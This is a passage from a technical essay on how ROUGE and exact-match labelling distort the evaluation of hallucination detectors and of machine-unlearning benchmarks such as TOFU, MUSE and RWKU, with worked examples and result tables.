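| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 76.6% | 0.738 |
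| Exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 64.6% | 0.675 |

On TriviaQA, the choice of rule hardly affected the AUROC of semantic entropy, although it changed the model's apparent accuracy by 11 points. The choice mattered more on CoQA, where the answers are longer and more varied.

These checks support the rule only for short answers. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT, a family of models that continue a text in the same style, and their TriviaQA prompt contained ten questions with answers of a few words. A model that imitates those examples rarely exceeds the five-word limit. Chat models often reply in full sentences, and then the limit matters a lot.

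Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar soon ran into this problem themselves. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), written with Kossen, they asked models for complete sentences. They kept a word-overlap cut-off, now 0.5, for a side experiment with short phrases. They wrote that "this measure fails" for sentences, because a long answer overlaps too little with a short reference, so they had GPT-4 compare the two texts instead.

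Other researchers kept using ROUGE. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier studies of uncertainty in generated text, five of which labelled answers with ROUGE. Qiu and Miikkulainen adopted the 0.3 rule in *Semantic Density* (2024) but also tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. Their own method ranked first at every cut-off, and its AUROC generally rose as the cut-off rose, while the AUROC of most competing methods fell.

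### Exact matching in question answering

Research on question answering has long used an even stricter rule called exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to one of the references, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested this rule on 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Twelve systems produced 1,490 different answers. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and a third person settled the 202 disagreements.

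The table shows four of the systems. OpenAI's InstructGPT answered from memory, while DPR and EMDR² looked up Wikipedia passages. The word-overlap F1 ignores word order, as ROUGE-1 does.

| System | Exact match | Average word-overlap F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |
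| DPR | 45.9% | 52.3 | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% |

Exact match ranked the two versions of InstructGPT last among the 12 systems, but human judges ranked the version with examples first and the other joint fourth. Kendall's τ between the automatic and human rankings was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for the F1 score, so partial credit for overlap helped only a little. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) also reports that lexical matching and human judgement rank the models in considerably different orders.

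Exact match marked 493 answers wrong that people accepted. About half meant the same as a reference but used different words or extra ones. Another fifth were answers to questions with many possible answers, such as an example of a government monopoly in the United States. In 15%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" instead of "July 4, 1960". The remaining 14% came from ambiguous questions and wrong references. No cut-off can correct a wrong reference, such as "K'iche" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, when the right answer is "Mestizos".

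Better references help. In a second dataset, CuratedTREC, the references are patterns that match several forms of an answer. Scoring with these patterns ranked the seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but it still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

Kamalloo and colleagues also asked InstructGPT to judge the answers, with the reference in the prompt. Its ranking had a τ of 0.75 with the human ranking. But it accepted 30 long answers that people had rejected for containing unsupported claims. These answers came from InstructGPT prompted without examples. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of them.

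### ROUGE labels against human labels

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues tested the 0.3 rule on answers that Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, gave to NQ-Open questions. Three people labelled each of 200 answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and refusals counted as incorrect. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers compared the human labels with those from ROUGE and from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was given the question, the reference and the answer.

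Precision and recall here describe labels instead of words. Precision is the share of the answers a method labels false that people also labelled false, and recall is the share of the false answers that the method finds.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

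Only one set of counts closely fits these figures. People labelled 70 of the 200 answers false, and ROUGE and the judge each labelled 67 of those false. ROUGE also labelled 100 of the 130 correct answers false, while the judge did so for 24. So almost all of ROUGE's errors on this data were rejections of correct answers, as in the example "The capital of France is Paris".

The researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. One of the two must be wrong in every such case, so including many of them makes both methods look worse than they would on random answers. The methods must have agreed on some of the 200 answers, because otherwise exactly one method would have flagged each false answer, and the two recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91. The counts imply that the methods disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the answers, and that people sided with the judge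 in at least 79% of those cases.

On all the Mistral answers from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, asked here without the passages), ROUGE's precision was 0.629, or 0.738 when the prompt included five example answers. Both figures use the judge's labels as the standard instead of people's, but they suggest that 0.401 underestimates ROUGE's precision in ordinary use.

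The labels also changed the models' apparent accuracy. Without examples in the prompt, Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. With examples, the figures for Llama, a model from Meta, were 28.1% and 29.2%. ROUGE can also overestimate accuracy. On SQuAD with examples, Llama answered 22.0% of the questions correctly according to ROUGE and 18.3% according to the judge.

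### Detectors measured with two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues then evaluated existing hallucination detectors twice, once with each set of labels. The table shows the AUROC on NQ-Open without examples in the prompt. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words, and Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied the model's internal states are. The detector in the last row uses only answer length, treating longer answers as more likely to be hallucinations.

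| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beats every detector on both models, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy is the best and length falls behind most of the others.

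The study's headline figure is a drop of "up to 45.9%", for perplexity on Mistral. The researchers calculated it by dividing the difference by the lower score. Measured from the starting value of 0.852, the drop is 31%, which is still large. On TriviaQA, however, semantic entropy's score on Llama rose from 0.769 with ROUGE labels to 0.832 with the judge's labels. The gaps were also smaller when the prompt contained example answers, especially for Llama, because the answers then resembled the references more closely.

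### How length bias rewards a length detector

Labelling errors don't always favour particular detectors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens if the errors have nothing to do with the detector's score. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to:

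measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with 0.70 scores 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector stays ahead. As long as a + b is greater than 1, random errors can't make a useful detector look better than it is. Random errors in the ROUGE labels therefore don't easily explain perplexity's rise from 0.584 to 0.852 on Mistral.

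Errors tied to length can have this effect. Suppose a model gives four answers to the question about the capital of France, and the detector again treats longer answers as more suspicious.

| Answer | Words | True label | ROUGE-L F1 | Label at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Paris | 3 | right | 0.50 | right |
| I think it is Lyon | 5 | wrong | 0 | wrong |
| The capital of France is Lyon | 6 | wrong | 0 | wrong |
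| The capital city of France today is Paris | 8 | right | 0.22 | wrong |

With the true labels, the wrong answer is longer in two of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. ROUGE labels the correct eight-word answer wrong because it is long. Only "It is Paris" then counts as right, and because all the other answers are longer, the detector's AUROC becomes a perfect 1.

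A detector can benefit from answer length without counting words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer grows, and a detector based on it tends to give long answers higher uncertainty scores. In Janiak and colleagues' data, the correlation between Eigenscore and answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. They also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

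False answers still tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so the link between length and error isn't only an artefact of ROUGE. When the prompt included examples, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. A new detector should therefore have to outperform length on labels that don't themselves depend on length.

Santilli and colleagues found the same problem across four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty methods. Answer length did well when the labels came from F1 overlap and came last when they came from LLM judges. They also had people rate 450 answers. The LLM judges agreed best with these ratings, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every word of the reference in order. Recall avoids the length bias but, as in the McDonald example, it accepts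 lists of guesses. The best cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 differed between datasets.

Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of labelling rule. In question-answering tests by Ielanskyi and colleagues, answer length ranked among the top three methods in 31% of cases when they averaged over several LLM judges, and in 56% when they picked the rule most favourable to it. They recommend averaging over several judges because individual judges also vary.

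### Labelling rules in 2026

Recent studies of hallucination still use different rules for marking answers correct. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.7 or its score from BLEURT, a trained model that compares meanings, is above 0.5. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) uses a word-overlap F1 cut-off of 0.5 for SQuAD and an LLM judge for three other datasets.

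Others count an answer as correct if it contains the reference as a string of letters. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) checked this rule by hand on 750 answers in five languages. It was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses the same rule and lists some of its errors. A short reference can match inside an unrelated word, as "two" does in "network", and the rule labels a refusal as a hallucination.

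*CHORD* (2026) uses an LLM judge because of the errors in ROUGE-L labels, and it groups refusals such as "I don't know" with the correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* also uses an LLM judge but counts these refusals as hallucinations.

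## Why unlearning benchmarks adopted ROUGE

Researchers first used word overlap in unlearning to check whether a model could still recite a passage from its training data. Counting shared words comes close to measuring the harm when a model prints a stranger's home address or a page of a novel, because that harm lies in the exact words. Later tests used the same kind of score to decide whether a model still knows a fact, but shared words are weaker evidence of that.

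### Reciting training text

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) describes an early approach. It was motivated by cases like Iruda, a chatbot whose makers were sued in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and 200-token passages from its training data that were fairly easy to extract. The researchers reversed the usual training procedure on these passages and then measured two things.

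Memorization Accuracy is the share of positions in a passage where the model's most likely next token, given the true text up to that point, matches the real one.

To compute Extraction Likelihood, Jang and colleagues cut a passage at one point, give the model everything before the cut, and collect its greedy continuation. They then calculate the share of 10-grams in that continuation that also occur in the real remainder, and average this share over all possible cuts. In ROUGE terms, the share is n-gram precision, except that a repeated n-gram counts as a match every time it appears.

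They ran both measures on 10,000 unseen passages and counted a passage as forgotten once it scored no higher than the average of those. They didn't require either score to reach zero because much of any text is predictable, so a model can guess parts of a passage it has never seen. The table shows the results for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| | Extraction Likelihood | Memorization Accuracy |
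|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.6% | 92.2% |
| After unlearning | 1.9% | 30.4% |
| Average on unseen text | 5.7% | 33.3% |

One example passage was a publisher's list of its offices worldwide. Given the first 100 tokens, the original model reproduced all the rest. After unlearning, it reproduced about 3%.

Extraction Likelihood is strict because it counts only matching runs of ten tokens. If a model copied a passage but changed every tenth token, Extraction Likelihood would be close to zero, while ROUGE-L would be 0.9. Extraction Likelihood is also slow, because the model must write a new continuation from each of the 190 cuts in a 200-token passage. *UNDIAL* (2024) saves time by testing only every fortieth position, which leaves four cuts.

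### Summaries and Harry Potter

ROUGE entered unlearning through a summarization task. In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, Chen and Yang (2023) trained models to summarize conversations, then simulated requests to delete all the conversations of certain speakers. They judged forgetting by how badly the model did its task on the deleted data after unlearning. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which were already the normal scores for summaries, and used accuracy for a second task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

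Chen and Yang's results table marks lower scores on the deleted conversations as better, with no lower limit. Their own method reduced ROUGE-L from 62.7 to 37.2, which counts as better than the 42.0 of a model retrained without those conversations. Jang and colleagues had used unseen text to decide how low was low enough, but Chen and Yang's table has no such threshold.

In the same month, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make a Llama 2 chat model forget the Harry Potter books, and they didn't use ROUGE. Many of their prompts had no single right answer. One asked for a short story in the style of the books, and another began "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model completed the second prompt with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and the altered one with "a talking cat and a dragon".

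They wrote 300 such prompts with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 sort the model's replies into four groups. Replies with names or details unique to the books counted five times as much as replies that brought up wizards or fantasy without a hint from the prompt. Lucky guesses and unrelated replies did not count. The familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. A second score, the total probability that the model gave to next words specific to the books, fell from 0.244 to 0.006 on a set of 30 prompts.

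Eldan and Russinovich already used a language model, GPT-4, as a judge in one of the first unlearning studies, but they found it inaccurate enough that they checked the final model's replies by hand. They also expected determined users to find knowledge that their prompts had missed, and they published the model so that others could try.

### TOFU's invented authors

Maini and colleagues built TOFU in 2024 because they thought such evaluations were ad hoc. One difficulty with Harry Potter is that nobody knows how many documents in a model's training data mention him, so nobody can produce a model trained without them. TOFU avoids this by using 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 in all.

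In a first draft, most of the invented authors were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in August, and their book titles were full of words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Maini and colleagues then chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took words for the titles from a dataset of real books.

They trained existing models on all 4,000 questions, and the models learned the material well, with Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-L recall rising to 0.98. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions) and leave the others alone. The work it may do can grow only in proportion to the number of questions it has to remove. A retain model is easy to make because it needs only the same short training without those authors.

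The test after unlearning covers four sets of questions: the forget set, the retain set, questions about real authors, and questions about general facts. Real authors are a related subject that the model learned about elsewhere, so worse answers about them show how far the side effects spread. Three measures apply to each set.

The first is ROUGE-L recall on greedy answers, the "surrogate for accuracy" quoted earlier. The second is the probability the model gives to the reference answer. A long answer has a low probability simply because it multiplies many numbers below 1, so TOFU corrects for length:

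corrected probability = P(answer | question)^(1 / number of tokens)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36 and the corrected probability is 0.6. For questions about real authors and general facts, TOFU instead uses the right answer's share of the total probability across several choices.

Probability and ROUGE detect different failures. Unlearning may make the greedy answers worse while the reference answer stays probable, which only ROUGE would detect. It may also change the greedy answer without changing the probability of the true one, which Maini and colleagues call an "illusion of forgetting".

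The third measure, the Truth Ratio, compares wrong answers with a right one:

Truth Ratio = average corrected probability of five wrong answers / corrected probability of a paraphrased right answer

GPT-4 wrote these answers, as in the Carmen Montenegro example. The paraphrase matters because training on the reference's exact wording makes that wording unusually probable for the model.

Suppose the paraphrase about Historical Fiction has a corrected probability of 0.60 and the five wrong answers average 0.15. The Truth Ratio is 0.25, so the true genre is clearly more probable than the wrong ones. If unlearning changed these figures to 0.20 and 0.18, the ratio would be 0.9 and the model would give the true genre little more probability than the others. If unlearning instead only taught the model to open its reply with a refusal, ROUGE-L would fall almost to zero, but the Truth Ratio would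 stay at 0.25 as long as the true genre remained four times as probable as the average wrong answer.

### Model Utility and Forget Quality

TOFU reduces these figures to two numbers. One is Model Utility, which measures what the model can still do. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers between 0 and 1, which are the three measures on each of the three sets that the model should still know. (The Truth Ratio enters as 1 minus the ratio, or 0 if that is negative, so that higher is better.) A single low number pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45.

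Forget Quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles a retain model on the forget set. Each model gets a Truth Ratio for every question in the set, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two collections of ratios. For every possible value, the test finds the share of each model's ratios at or below that value, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares. A small difference suggests that the collections have the same distribution. Forget Quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the distributions were the same. A value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the models at the usual threshold.

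The largest difference that passes the test depends on the number of questions. It is about 1.36 × √(2/n) for two collections of equal size n, according to the formula Maini and colleagues give.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest difference that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.10 |

A method can therefore pass more easily on the smallest forget set, because 40 questions give the test less evidence. But none of the four methods in the original study reached 0.05 there. Some did on the larger sets, but only with models that had become unusable.

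A known weakness of Forget Quality is that a model that produces gibberish can have much the same Truth Ratios as a retain model, because it may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. Maini and colleagues rely on Model Utility to detect such models.

Neither number includes ROUGE on the forget set. Maini and colleagues wrote that ROUGE and similar scores, as Chen and Yang had used them, "only paint an incomplete picture" of unlearning. They gave three reasons: an answer can be phrased in several ways, a model may decline to answer while still containing the information, and a method may change a model's replies to one phrasing of a question but not to others. They also wanted Forget Quality to measure whether two models are alike, and two models can have equally low ROUGE scores without being alike.

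TOFU still calculates ROUGE-L on the forget set. One of its charts tracks all three measures on all four sets during unlearning, and the caption describes lower ROUGE-L on the forget set as better. Later researchers could adopt that interpretation without the paper's warnings about it.

### MUSE's two uses of ROUGE

In MUSE, Lee and colleagues test separately whether a model can recite a text and whether it knows what the text contains, and they score both with ROUGE. They run both tests on BBC news articles published after August 2023 and on the Harry Potter books.

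To test recitation, MUSE gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the original using ROUGE-L F1. Jang and colleagues used a similar test, but MUSE splits each passage at only one point. ROUGE-L can detect near copies that a ten-token match would miss.

Like TOFU, MUSE tests knowledge by asking questions and comparing the answers with references, but it builds the references differently. GPT-4 read an excerpt and wrote a question that only the excerpt could answer. It then had to copy the answer exactly from the excerpt, using the shortest sufficient span, at most a phrase. Lee and colleagues discarded any pair whose answer didn't appear word for word in the excerpt.

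One question asks what percentage of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023 came from the US, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The reference is "69%". TOFU's references are full sentences, so its equivalent might be "The US accounted for 69% of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023". The table gives scores for three answers against each reference, using recall for the sentence, as TOFU does, and F1 for the short reference, as MUSE does.

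| Answer | Correct? | Recall against the sentence | F1 against "69%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | yes | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| The US accounted for 50% of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023 | no | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| The US accounted for 69% of Israel's arms imports between 2019 and 2023 | yes | 1.00 | 0.14 |

The wrong answer scores more than ten times as high as the bare correct one when the reference is the full sentence. It scores zero against the short reference, which has no template words for it to match. In the terms used earlier, k, the number of words that carry the fact, now equals m, the number of words in the reference. There are also few ways to reword such a short span.

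The short reference doesn't fully solve the problem. F1 still penalizes the third answer for its length, as it did the long-winded answer about Stuart McDonald. Some spans also contain extra words. For a question about who would moderate an online event, the reference is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks". The correct answer "David Sacks" gets an F1 of 0.67, and the wrong answer "tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" gets 0.50.

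Lee and colleagues aim for an unlearned model that behaves like a retrained one on any measure, but they apply this standard loosely when discussing their results. They say most methods perform "exceptionally well" on the two ROUGE tests, even though these methods often score below the retrained model. MUSE also tests whether an outsider can detect that the forget set was in the training data, and on that test it counts scores too far from the retrained model's in either direction as failures.

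### Famous people and a competition

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) returned to real knowledge. Its targets are 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, and a model must forget one of them, such as Stephen King, without harming what it knows about related subjects. The test supplies only the person's name, with no text to forget or retain, because a company that receives a deletion request may not know which training documents it concerns.

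RWKU has 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge: sentences with a blank to fill, direct questions, and questions designed to trick the model into revealing that knowledge, for example by role play. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that LLaMA3 8B had answered correctly, so the model had the knowledge before unlearning. They score the blanks by ROUGE-L recall, and a lower score is better. The answer is often a name or a short phrase, so ROUGE suits it for the same reason it suits MUSE's short references.

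But RWKU has no retain model. These people appear all over the training data, so making one would mean finding every document that mentions them and training a large model from scratch. Without a retain model, researchers can't calculate Forget Quality, and they don't know what a model that had never heard of Stephen King would normally score, so zero becomes the target by default.

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a competition, took a similar approach and received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The teams had to remove three kinds of document from two open models: invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers and home addresses, and real biographies from Wikipedia. They sent in their code, and the organizers ran it on documents the teams had never seen, because a team could otherwise have trained a fresh model on the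 retain set alone and won without unlearning anything.

For each kind of document, one test asked the model to complete a text and scored the result with ROUGE-L. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose ROUGE because it gives weight to the recall of sensitive information. A second test asked questions with one short answer and used exact match, which is reasonable for a phone number. Three kinds of document, two tests, and two data sets (forget and retain) gave 12 scores. According to *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), by one of the teams, each forget-set score was subtracted from 1, and the harmonic mean of the 12 resulting values made up one third of the final score. On the completion test, the best possible forget-set result was therefore a ROUGE-L of zero.

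The other two thirds were accuracy on general knowledge and a test that tries to detect whether particular texts were in the training data. Ramakrishna and colleagues added the training-data test because a model can keep sensitive information and still have low ROUGE and exact-match scores. The results supported this reasoning. The runner-up on the larger model averaged 0.944 on the 12 scores, above the winner's 0.827, but scored only 0.048 out of 1 on the training-data test, where the winner scored 0.847. By the organizers' formula, 0.048 means the test could separate forgotten texts from unfamiliar ones almost perfectly.

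### How Forget ROUGE became a main measure

Forget ROUGE is the average ROUGE-L score on the forget set, with lower usually read as better. By 2025, ROUGE was more common than the Truth Ratio, the measure preferred in the TOFU paper. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), which lists the studies that used each measure, has 47 entries for ROUGE, 19 for the Truth Ratio, and 14 for language models acting as judges. Of the 31 studies it lists as using TOFU, 24 appear under ROUGE and 17 under the Truth Ratio. The survey doesn't separate ROUGE on the forget set from ROUGE on the retain set, so these counts don't show exactly how many studies used it to measure forgetting.

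The practice continued in 2026. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RWKU to models that fill in blanked-out words step by step instead of writing from left to right, and scores all three levels of forgetting probes with ROUGE-L. *Confess What You Know* (2026) also uses RWKU and states that a lower ROUGE-L on the forget set means more effective unlearning. *Decouple to Forget* uses a Knowledge Forget Rate and a Knowledge Retain Rate alongside ROUGE-L.

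Part of the explanation is that researchers disagree about the goal of unlearning. The survey describes three views: the model should not produce the forgotten content, it should reply that it doesn't know, or it should behave like a retrained model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that accept its presence and suppress it in the output. A low Forget ROUGE is a direct sign of success if the goal is only to keep certain words out of the replies, but not if the goal is to remove the knowledge or match a retrained model. Researchers can report the same scores for any of these goals, and a reader may not notice which one they had in mind.

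Forget Quality is also harder to use than ROUGE because it needs a retain model and its values can be difficult to interpret. Before any unlearning, Llama-2-7B's p-value on the largest forget set was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A method could raise that a billionfold and still fail the test, while a fall in ROUGE from 0.98 to 0.40 is easy to understand.

### Practical reasons

ROUGE needs only the text of the answers. The Truth Ratio needs the probability of each token in six prepared answers. Companies that offer models over the internet often don't disclose these probabilities, and masked diffusion models don't produce them in the usual left-to-right way.

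ROUGE also needs no person or trained model to act as a judge. Maini and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on two models and three forget sets, for five passes through the data. Scoring every forget-set answer after each pass means scoring 25,600 answers. A program can compare that many short texts with their references almost immediately, but people would need weeks. ROUGE's advantage over language model judges has shrunk, since they are now cheap enough to label whole datasets, as in *The Illusion of Progress*. Most of the remaining work is generating the answers, which every scoring method except the probability-based ones requires.

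Eldan and Russinovich's trouble with GPT-4 as a judge in 2023 was also a good reason to prefer a fixed formula. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives examples from RWKU in which ROUGE makes unlearning look better or worse than it was, and reports that a newer language model judge agrees well with people. The instructions for that judge are to accept some answers that word overlap handles badly, such as a surname without the first name or a date in a different format.

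Repeatability is a stronger argument for ROUGE. A company may change or withdraw a judge model it hosts, but a research group can rerun the same ROUGE test years later.

The last reason is habit. Researchers who propose a new unlearning method have to show that it beats older ones, which have published ROUGE scores on TOFU, MUSE or RWKU. Omitting ROUGE would make the comparison harder, so each new study reports it and adds to the scores that later studies are compared against. But, as with summaries, the scores are comparable only if the settings match. Researchers can avoid that problem by rerunning the older methods under the same conditions, and they could calculate a different measure at the same time.

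## What a ROUGE score shows about forgetting

Researchers use a low Forget ROUGE to support three different claims: that a model no longer reproduces the text it learned from, that it no longer stores the facts in that text, and that it behaves like a retain model. One claim can be true when another is false. For example, a model that refuses every question no longer reproduces the text, but it may still store the facts, and it doesn't behave like a retain model.

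### Reproducing the text

Word overlap suits claims about whether a model can reproduce a text, because those claims are about wording. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) reports scores from MUSE's recitation test on the Harry Potter books. A Llama 2 model trained on the books scored 99.8 out of 100 and a model retrained without them scored 14.3, which leaves little doubt about which one can recite them.

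The gap is narrower if the model memorized less. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, trained Mistral-7B once on 400 excerpts from the same books and had it continue each excerpt from its first 200 tokens. Its ROUGE-L rose from 9.0 to 17.0, so a test of whether unlearning undid that training has a range of only eight points.

Short secrets are harder to detect with ROUGE. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), runners-up in the unlearning competition, point out in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that a long answer can differ from the reference almost everywhere and still leak an email address, which ROUGE-L would probably miss. If the address counts as one word and the reference has m words, leaking it changes recall by at most 1/m.

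Suppose a 100-word biography contains an email address, and a model writes something quite different about the same person. Common words in the same order might give its text a recall of 0.15, or 0.16 if the text also contains the address. A model that recites the biography word for word but gets the address wrong has a recall of 0.99, although the person would much rather see that output than the one that scored 0.16.

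The competition's exact-match questions partly covered this case, but Xu and colleagues think these questions can also miss knowledge when the wording changes slightly. Testers can also search the whole output for a specific email address or phone number, since these have few correct forms.

### Knowing the fact

The table shows three answers that Llama 2 models gave after unlearning some of TOFU's authors, taken from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports the recall for the Eiffel Tower answer. The other two figures follow from the printed texts if the software splits words at hyphens and slashes, as Google's package does.

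| Question | Correct answer | Unlearned model's answer | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date (forget set) | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti | "Fatima Al-Sabah", in a full sentence | 0.39 |
| Number of novels by Yevgeny Grimkov (retain set) | nine | five, followed by a list of titles | 0.88 |
| Location of the Eiffel Tower (general facts) | Paris | Paris, France, followed by "work work work" | 1.00 |

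The first answer contains no part of the author's name, but it shares nine of the reference's 23 tokens in order. Nearly all of these are details of the birth that were already in the question. The correct name by itself, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", would have a recall of only 0.17.

The other two answers show damage that is hard to see from recall. The model should still have known how many novels Grimkov published, but one wrong word in a sentence of eight lowers recall only a little. The answer about the Eiffel Tower breaks down after the correct fact, and the text that follows doesn't lower recall.

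Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, compare three replies to a question about how fans can contact a person called Priya Gupta. One is nonsensical ("at at."), one reveals an email address, and one vaguely mentions "conventional electronic communication channels". They consider the vague reply the best because it is fluent and relevant and reveals no private information.

If the reference is "Fans can contact Priya Gupta by email at priya.gupta@delhimail.in", the scores depend on how the software treats the address.

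| Reply | Leaks the address? | Recall, address as one word | Recall, address as four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| at at. | no | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| priya.gupta@delhimail.in | yes | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fans can reach out through conventional electronic communication channels. | no | 0.22 | 0.17 |

If the address counts as one word, the only reply that leaks it ties for the lowest score, and the reply that Xu and colleagues prefer appears to show the least forgetting. Splitting the address gives the leak the highest score, but nonsense still looks better than the harmless sentence.

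The same study compares two methods on TOFU with a second measure, which counts an answer as forgotten if it contains few of the reference's key names and details or contradicts the reference. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the reference answers as bad replies, had a lower Forget ROUGE than the study's own method, 0.24 against 0.29. But the second measure counted only 68% of NPO's answers as forgotten, compared with 81% of the other method's. Xu and colleagues designed both the second method and the measure, so the measure may favor their method, but the result would also be expected if their model keeps the old sentence and replaces the fact.

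*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) found both kinds of mismatch in TOFU outputs. Some gave wrong facts in the old sentence pattern and scored high, while others gave the right facts in new words and scored low. The researchers therefore showed GPT-4o each answer with the true answer, some wrong answers and the retain model's answer, and asked which of these best matched its facts, if any. GPT-4o chose correctly for 96% of the 200 answers they checked by hand. The table shows results for OLMo-2-7B, an open model, after several methods tried to make it forget 20 authors.

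| Method | Forget ROUGE | Answers closest to the true one |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.71 | 81% |
| GradDiff | 0.42 | 55% |
| UNDIAL | 0.39 | 52% |
| NPO | 0.33 | 29% |
| MSA (the study's own method) | 0.33 | 16% |
| RMU | 0.14 | 8% |

The two columns rank the methods in much the same order, so ROUGE carried information about forgetting here. Individual scores are harder to interpret. About half of UNDIAL's answers were still closest to the truth, although its score of 0.39 suggests nearly complete success when compared with the retain model's 0.37. NPO and MSA have the same ROUGE score, but NPO's answers matched the truth almost twice as often.

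### Behaving like a retain model

A model that has never seen the forget set still scores above zero on it. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L recall of 0.364 for Llama-2-7B and 0.440 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, before either had trained on TOFU's invented authors. Retain models, which have learned the style of the answers by training on the other authors, score about the same.

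| Model | Authors in the forget set | Forget ROUGE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, retain model | 2 | 0.38 | Ji and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, retain model | 10 | 0.39 | Ji and colleagues |
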